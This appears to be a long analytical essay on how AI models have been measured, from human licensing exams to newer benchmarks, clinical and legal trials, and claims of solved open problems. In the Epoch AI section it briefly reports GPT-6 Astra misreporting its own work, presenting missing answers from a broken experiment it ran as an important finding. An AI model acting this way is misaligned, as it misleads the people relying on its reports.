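All three models in the Oxford trial are now old. More recent tests on written questions show progress, but some of the problems remain. A November 2026 study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models at answering patients' questions about respiratory problems. But all three made major safety errors and sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care. No patients took part, so the study can't show whether people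 now benefit more from using a chatbot than they did in 2024.

### Changing the exam questions

Researchers have also altered exam questions to test whether models reason or recognize familiar patterns. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. A model that had worked out the original answer by reasoning should choose the new option, since that answer was no longer listed.

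| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Fewer correct, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 |

The drops are large, but shallow pattern matching may not explain all of them. Medical exams usually ask for the best available option. When "None of the other answers" is on the list, a candidate must instead decide whether the second-best option is good enough, which may be harder for people too. The study had no human comparison group, so we don't know how many points a medical student would have lost.

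The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops in score. They had scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash on the original questions, so those scores could not have shown that the reasoning models were much less sensitive to the change.

GPT-5 showed a related weakness in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), which tested it on New England Journal of Medicine questions with the necessary images removed. GPT-5 got 66.3 percent right with the images and 37.7 percent without them, when guessing would have scored about 20 percent. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent without the images because it often refused to answer. A doctor who can't see the scan should also refuse, but a model that guesses will score higher on an exam that counts correct answers.

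An April 2026 study in JAMA Network Open tested models on successive stages of a case instead of on single questions. According to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*, it gave 29 written cases to 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* reports that every model failed on more than 80 percent of the questions about differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure, presumably including a good list with one omission, which makes the result sound worse than it is. Still, making that list is a large part of a doctor's job, and licensing exams usually print it for the candidate.

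### Doctors with an AI assistant

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for. In late 2023, 50 American physicians worked through up to six difficult cases in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources. Graders, who did not know which physicians could use GPT-4, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

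Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so memorized answers can't explain that result. But it is based on only three runs and used a prompt that the researchers had refined, whereas the physicians had to work out for themselves how to use the chatbot. The researchers had also summarized each case in advance, so GPT-4 didn't have to question or examine a patient.

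GPT-4's high exam scores therefore carried over to a harder written test with new questions, but they did not predict how much a doctor would gain from having the model available.

The result was better when physicians had to decide how to treat a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five such cases. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The review suggests that differences in the tasks, the available information or the scoring may explain why the two trials had different results.

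*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that enrolled 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The trial included 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. For about half of them, GPT-4o automatically read the notes they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

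Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest improvement. Expert reviewers, however, judged that clinicians with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans.

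The reviewers also examined 1,000 cases in which GPT-4o had shown a red signal. They rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified in 284. As in Oxford, the model often offered useful information that did not affect the final decision.

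Trials take so long that evidence about current models is scarce. For *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four medical databases in the summer of 2026 for peer-reviewed studies of doctors making diagnoses with AI. The review included only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, the one by Goh and colleagues, which was by then more than two years old. The evidence was much stronger for AI that reads medical images. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Researchers judged the AI by the cancers that women turned out to have, a far better guide to its usefulness than a medical exam.

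### What the bar exam could not test

Courts have sanctioned lawyers for invented citations, but the bar exam was badly suited to revealing this fault in a model. Its multiple-choice questions require no citations, and its performance tests supply the legal sources, so a model could do very well on those parts and still make up cases in a brief.

Companies that sell legal research tools said they had largely solved this problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said CoCounsel, its assistant built on GPT-4, "does not make up facts".

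*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and GPT-4, on more than 200 legal questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but still did so between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42 percent. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent.

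Many of these errors did not involve invented cases. In a preliminary test, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A citation can be real and correctly linked but still be useless or misleading, so LexisNexis's promise was narrower than it sounded. The rates may overstate how often lawyers see errors in everyday use, because Magesh and colleagues wrote their questions to find weaknesses. They also did not test CoCounsel.

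### Law students with an AI assistant

Three of the four Minnesota professors who had given ChatGPT their law exams later tested whether GPT-4 helped people do legal work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports what they describe as the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. According to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, 60 law students drafted a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo, with or without GPT-4. In blind grading, GPT-4 improved the quality of the work only slightly and inconsistently, but students worked much faster with it.

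The main benefit was speed, which is a modest result for a model that had supposedly outscored most law graduates. A firm might still value it highly, since clients often pay by the hour, but nobody could have predicted it from a bar exam percentile.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial, which used two newer tools, o1-preview (an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model) and Vincent AI (a legal product that retrieves sources before it answers). According to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), the participants were 127 students from two law schools. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, and the researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism (Michigan Law, 2025).

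O1-preview and Vincent AI both improved the quality of the students' work on four of the six tasks and raised productivity on five, with significant gains of 50 to 130 percent. O1-preview made the students' analysis deeper, and Vincent AI did not introduce more hallucinations. Schwarcz and colleagues call the gains in quality a marked contrast with the earlier research on GPT-4. The two trials used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but improvement on realistic assignments is better evidence about legal work than exam scores are.

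The students may also have learned from using AI. In a later trial that Schwarcz discussed on the American Arbitration Association's podcast, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early in a legal task did better afterward, even without it. Martínez had worried that the bar exam publicity would discourage students from learning legal skills. The trial does not address their motivation, but it suggests that using AI need not weaken their skills.

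### Exam scores as a sign of general ability

Defenders of exam scores can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that a bar exam score may be a rough measure of a model's general capability, even if it is weak evidence that the model could practice law. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 in subjects as different as biology and law, as one would expect if its general capability had improved.

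Sühr and colleagues object that the scores may rise together because of the models' size and the amount of text they learned from, which may or may not be the same thing as intelligence. Agreement between benchmarks does not show that they measure intelligence if they all share the same flaw. Averages also depend on arbitrary choices. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a model can raise its overall score much more by improving in law, although few people would consider law a better sign of intelligence.

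In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate a language model's size from its ability. Psychologists study human abilities with latent factor models, which look for a few hidden traits that could explain why certain test scores are correlated. Applied to language models, this method finds one dominant factor that largely reflects the number of parameters. The method doesn't account for size because people have no equivalent to a parameter count. Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict performance from size, but these laws ignore errors in the benchmarks.

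Kearns combined the two methods in a model where a language model's size influences a set of abilities, which in turn influence its benchmark scores, with some random error. When Kearns fitted this combined model to results from a public ranking of language models, the dominant factor disappeared. The combined model also predicted scores more accurately than the scaling-law method did on tasks that were not used to fit it.

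This partly supports the defense. Benchmark scores contain information about abilities that carry over to other tests, but much of what looks like general ability may just reflect model size. Kearns used reasoning and language tasks, not licensing exams or professional work, so the results can't show which abilities a bar exam score reflects.

The exam scores correctly showed that GPT-4 was a much stronger model than GPT-3.5. For someone judging GPT-4 in March 2023, it may not have mattered much whether the scores reflected the model's intelligence or its size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

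### Early signs and lasting objections

In law, exam scores and usefulness have at least risen together. GPT-3.5 failed the bar exam. GPT-4 passed it and slightly improved the quality of law students' work, and o1-preview improved it more. The final version of o1 also did much better than GPT-4 on the LSAT. But this comparison covers only a few models, and Vincent AI also produced gains by giving its model access to legal sources, a benefit that exam scores would not have measured.

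If the scores were early signs, they were poor guides to timing. Schwarcz and colleagues reported clear gains in the quality of lawyers' work from a randomized trial two years after the March 2023 report that GPT-4 was in the top 10 percent, and they needed newer tools to get those gains. Readers of the 2023 report could reasonably have expected GPT-4 to improve lawyers' work at once.

The objection that exams cover only a small part of a job has held up best. Licensing exams don't test for the problems found in the studies: the Oxford participants didn't fully describe their symptoms, the Kenyan clinicians often set good advice aside, and the legal research tools misread their sources.

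The claim that models rely on shallow reasoning has held up less well. It fits the large drop in GPT-4o's score on the altered medical questions, but the reasoning models' scores dropped much less. By July 2025, models were also solving new International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which they could not have done by remembering similar questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2023 that the idea of ChatGPT replacing professionals remained "far-fetched". None of these trials tested replacement, because a person always made the final decision. Newer benchmarks such as OpenAI's GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals, test it more directly.

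They were right to ask for trials of professionals working with AI, but they also called direct comparisons between a professional and a model misguided. Goh and colleagues included such a comparison as a secondary analysis. Their main result alone would have suggested that GPT-4 had little to offer on difficult diagnoses, but the comparison makes it more likely that the physicians did not know how to use the model or when to believe it.

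## What model announcements report in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, Sam Altman told reporters that GPT-3 had been like a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like an expert with a PhD. He still compared models to people at different levels of education, but OpenAI no longer supported the comparison with scores from admission or licensing exams. The launch post first reported results on the AIME mathematics contest, then scores of 74.9 percent on a test of software repair, 84.2 percent on MMMU (questions with images, many from college exams and textbooks) and 46.2 percent on the hardest part of HealthBench, OpenAI's own medical benchmark.

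In November 2025, Google's announcement of Gemini 3 Pro gave the model's place in a public ranking, where users vote between two anonymous answers, and then its scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond. The AIME score was further down, in the results table. Six days later, Anthropic presented Claude Opus 4.5 as the best model for coding. Its results table still included a translated version of MMLU, and the post included one exam written for people, Anthropic's own hiring test.

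| Date | Model | What comes first | Exams and contests for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Mathematics, then software repair | AIME |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Users' votes, then expert-written questions | AIME, in the results table |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Software engineering | Anthropic's hiring test |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | "Nearly all tested benchmarks", software engineering first | None in the opening |
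| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Research mathematics, puzzles, hacking | None |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Finished projects and solved physics problems | None in the benchmark table |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Professional work and its cost | None in the benchmark charts |

OpenAI published 40 rows of scores with GPT-6 Astra, six more than in GPT-4's exam table, but none came from an exam written for people. The closest thing was a demonstration titled "Excel competition", listed beside one of the model filling in an American tax form. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, a far larger claim than any exam score, but left users to decide whether this model met the definition.

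Moonshot, a Chinese developer, even advertised a lower score. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

By November 2026, model announcements were reporting cost alongside scores. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, under the headline "A new standard for professional work", OpenAI promises better results for less money. The main example in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) is Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks that people don't take. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher on it than Claude Fable 5.2, at 5 percent of the cost.

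Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called that chart the most extreme example in a flattering selection, because it seemed to show Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting for no good reason. The setting also affects which model leads. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first on the company's own mix of benchmarks, but Mowshowitz points out that at the next setting down, Fable 5.2 ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 points.

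### Repairing software

SWE-bench Verified, the software test in the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 announcements, has 500 tasks from real open-source projects. The model gets a project's code and a user's report of a problem, and edits the code to fix it. A computer then runs tests that the model has not seen, including some that failed on the old code and some that passed. All of them must pass. Nobody judges whether a colleague would accept the result, so marking is fast and costs almost nothing.

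*The November Revolution*, a self-published history from Zero Shot Press, records that scores rose from the low 70s to nearly 80 percent during 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores. It had examined problems that its models kept failing and found that more than half had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official fixes from memory.

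The benchmarks that replaced human exams change so often that scores are hard to compare between launches. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3 percent on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, a coding benchmark from the software company Cognition. Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page listed the same model at 42.8 percent on FrontierCode 2.0. The lower score did not mean that GPT-6 Astra had become worse at programming, but a newspaper reader would have no way of knowing that.

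Leaked answers are also still a problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had already read about these flaws, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent on that version, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5 percent to 5.5 percent. The newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit. A sceptical engineer had run much the same experiment on GPT-4 with Codeforces problems, but this time the developer ran it and published the lower score.

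### Work that someone would pay for

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests more directly than the bar exam whether a model can do professional work. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied the files and a finished example for each. Another professional in the same occupation compares the model's work with the human example, without knowing which is which, and decides whether the model's work is better, as good or worse.

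The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, led OpenAI's first ranking with 47.6 percent. In December OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and said the model performed at the level of human experts.

GPT-5.2's result is very different on the Remote Labor Index, which uses almost the same standard. The index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. GPT-5.2 scores 2.5 percent, or six projects, in a chart in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

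The same model matched professionals 70.9 percent of the time on GDPval and 2.5 percent of the time on the freelance projects. The judges differed, but most of the gap must come from the tasks. GDPval's tasks are mainly to produce documents, slides and spreadsheets from a complete brief, whereas the freelance projects include animation, product design and architectural drawings. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and expected higher scores to go along with real usefulness. But they thought even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained.

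The low scores on the Remote Labor Index soon rose. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's table lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3 percent, or about 99 of the 240 projects, and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 percent.

Benchmark designers disagree about which occupations to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against sampling work by its share of the economy or from an official list of occupations, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do, because much of that work will never justify paying for the best models. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and quantitative trading. This selection suits investors who want to know where the most expensive models will be worth their price, but a government worried about employment needs one closer to OpenAI's selection for GDPval.

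In law, a benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, has replaced the bar exam. According to Newsroom America, GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on Harvey's legal assignments, and Harvey's head of applied research praised the model in the announcement. Harvey has a commercial interest in the result, as Casetext did in GPT-4's bar result. A lawyer could compare GPT-4's 298 out of 400 with the pass mark in their own state, but "more than doubled" could mean 7 percent against 3 or 70 against 30.

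OpenAI also relies on customers' testimony. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*, reports that Basis, an accounting startup that tested the model early, said its average time for long accounting jobs had fallen by half. Accountants can easily understand that figure, but nobody outside Basis can check it.

### Marking medical answers against a list

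OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 as an alternative to medical exam questions. It has 5,000 conversations about health, most of them invented, and the model writes the next reply. For each conversation, physicians wrote a list of things that a good reply should do or avoid, with points for each. The formula is

score = points earned ÷ maximum possible points

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The list might give 10 points for advising an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 8 for suggesting a wrong dose of aspirin. A reply that advises the ambulance but gets the dose wrong and asks nothing earns 2 points out of 15, or 13 percent. On a multiple-choice exam, a model that recognized the heart attack could have earned full marks.

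A language model marks the replies, because the 262 physicians who wrote the lists could not read every reply from every model. OpenAI found that its marking model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. The benchmark also includes answers that physicians wrote themselves. Those written without AI help scored below the newer models' answers, but this is weak evidence that the models gave better care, because typing long replies to strangers is not a normal part of a doctor's work.

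The September 2026 launch used a newer version, HealthBench Professional. After adjusting for answer length, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1 percent. OpenAI ran the test on Anthropic's models itself, used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers, and used Claude Opus 5 wherever Fable 5.1 refused to answer. HealthBench can't reveal the communication problems that the Oxford trial found, because no patients take part.

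### Time horizons and a new kind of scaled score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took a different approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). It paid people with relevant skills to do tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long they took. It then gave the tasks to AI models. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take people a minute or two and fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

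P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a sixteen-hour task.

A four-hour horizon refers to jobs that take people four hours. The model may finish them in minutes, but it fails half of them. People often misread the horizon as the time the model works, or as the length of job it can do reliably. The human times are also closer to a new employee's than to an experienced one's, because METR's contractors were new to the code they worked on. In one comparison, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

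The time horizon is also imprecise for the most capable models, because METR has few tasks that are long enough to test them. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to more than 20. But the trend over several years is steep enough that errors of that size don't hide it. METR's first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

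The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with the rapid turnover of benchmarks. Two models may have no recent test in common, just as two students may have sat the SAT in different years. Exam boards handle this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

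C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Each benchmark links the models tested on it, so Epoch AI can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if no single test suits both.

Epoch AI's scaled score isn't based on human candidates, so nobody can say what a law graduate would get. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The numbers happen to look like GRE scores, though Fable 5.2's record of 174 in November 2026 is above the GRE's maximum.

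The scores also change after publication. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, presumably because new results had changed the estimates. Lee also scored the models by subject. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167, so the overall ranking is a poor guide for choosing a model to write code.

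### The same models at Epoch AI's own desks

Epoch AI has since tested how well models that rank high on its index do its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks that the staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 65 percent, but this was still a failing result because every output would have gone back for correction if a colleague had submitted it.

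In one task, a model had to run a small pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read. An exam would not reveal either mistake, because it supplies the question and doesn't test whether a candidate notices a broken experiment.

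*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees.

The study covers a handful of tasks at one small research group, and its choice of tasks is biased. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score, much as filtering out solvable questions lowered the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The removed task is arguably the study's most useful result, because it identifies work that Epoch AI's staff have actually handed over.

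### Solved problems as proof of ability

The most striking claims in the autumn launches were about work the models had done, rather than test scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens by reporting that, before release, the models had solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices, and spent 30 hours turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

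OpenAI announced two results about prime numbers alongside GPT-6 Astra. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that limit to 240, and Astra helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

A model can't have memorized the answer to an open problem, so open problems avoid the worst difficulty with exam scores. They also need no pass mark. But a list of solved problems leaves out failures, which a benchmark score counts. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how many problems they tried, for how long, or how much the mathematicians who worked with the models contributed. GPT-4's exam table included its failure on the AMC 10, but the newer announcements list no failed attempts at problems about black holes.

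Outsiders can check some of these results completely. Any specialist can read OpenAI's published prime-gap proofs, for example. OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces inside the atomic nucleus, was harder to inspect at first. On November 12, Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists chosen by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version, but that OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof. The computer check settles whether the argument is correct, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what physicists think it means, and they can learn little from the written proof until they can read it.

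Announcements also don't always make clear which model produced a result. Anthropic attributed one of its physics calculations to Fable 5.2, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) found that the preprint names only an internal Claude research model, without a version. Customers who buy Fable 5.2 therefore can't be sure they are getting the model that did the calculation. OpenAI had earlier done something similar when its exam table featured a version of GPT-4 that customers could not yet use.

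In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that companies were harming the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that solving them had only ever been a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The mathematicians' objection is similar to Emily Bender's complaint about exams. A person who settles an old question has usually found ideas that others can use, but the mathematicians deny that the same follows when a company's model settles one. Their argument is persuasive as a judgment about mathematics, although OpenAI could reply that it publishes proofs for others to learn from. It weakens the launch claims much less, because the medallists did not dispute that the models had the ability.

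### Where people still give models exams

Anthropic's hiring test is the clearest remaining example of a human exam in model announcements. Applicants for its performance engineering team get a take-home exam in which they speed up a program for a simulated computer chip. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had beaten every human candidate within the two-hour limit. According to a footnote, the model made several attempts in parallel and kept the best, which applicants can't do. Without a time limit, it matched the best candidate.

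Anthropic pointed out in the same post that the exam does not test collaboration or communication. In January 2026 its engineer Tristan Hume wrote in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that more than 1,000 people had taken the exam, and that the company had to replace it because it could no longer distinguish strong applicants from those who had handed the work to Claude. No state had to rewrite its bar exam because of GPT-4, which candidates can't use during the exam.

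Elsewhere, national entrance exams still make news. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gave its Seed1.6 model the Shandong province papers from the 2025 gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and had teachers mark the written answers. The model scored 683 out of 750 in the humanities, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored it in the sciences. ByteDance was promoting the model to Chinese readers, who know how much a score of 683 can matter to a family.

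In Japan, the AI company LifePrompt tests new models on the national university entrance exam each January to show how fast they are improving. Kyodo reported in 2026 that OpenAI's latest model got perfect scores in nine of 15 subjects. The Todai Robot project had scored far lower on the exam's predecessor.

In December 2025, a team at Sogang University gave Korean and foreign models 50 mathematics problems, 20 of them from South Korea's national college entrance exam. The government was funding Korean models at the time, and the team wanted to know how far behind they were. The foreign models scored between 76 and 92 and the best Korean model scored 58, a result that Korean parents could easily understand.

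### What readers, outsiders and human candidates lost

The table compares the newer measures with those in the exam table by whether ordinary readers can interpret them, whether outsiders can repeat them, and how they compare AI with people.

| Measure | Ordinary readers | Outsiders | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam table | Understand it at once, often too generously | Can buy the papers, but must guess at some of the marking | Rank among many candidates |
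| Software repair | Understand the task, not the score | Can rerun the public tasks cheaply | None |
| GDPval | Understand it fairly well | Have 220 public tasks, but need professionals to judge | Blind, against one professional per task |
| Remote Labor Index | Understand it well | Need human judges | Against one paid freelancer per project |
| HealthBench | Can't tell a good score from a bad one | Can rerun it with the public marking lists | A limited set of physicians' answers |
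| Time horizon | Find it easy to grasp and easy to misread | Lack some of the tasks | How long people took |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Need a specialist's help | Can recalculate it from published scores | None |
| Solved problems | See that it matters, not how hard it was | Can check a published proof, but not how the model found it | Everyone who had tried |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are the best replacements for exam scores for a reader who wants to know what AI means for their own job. But they are slow and expensive to repeat, and developers have begun to keep some versions private. Mowshowitz's list of charts for GPT-6.2 Astra includes a second edition of GDPval marked "internal". Public tests may also be unsound. In Mantell and Stewart's summary of Epoch AI's latest reviews, one of eight benchmarks had passed, three were flawed, and four had too little published information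 to judge.

None of the new measures ranks a model among people. GPT-4's bar exam percentile was wrong, but Martínez could correct it using other candidates' published scores. GDPval compares a model's work with, for example, a single accountant's spreadsheet. If the model wins, a reader still doesn't know whether that accountant was among the best in the profession or did poor work that day.
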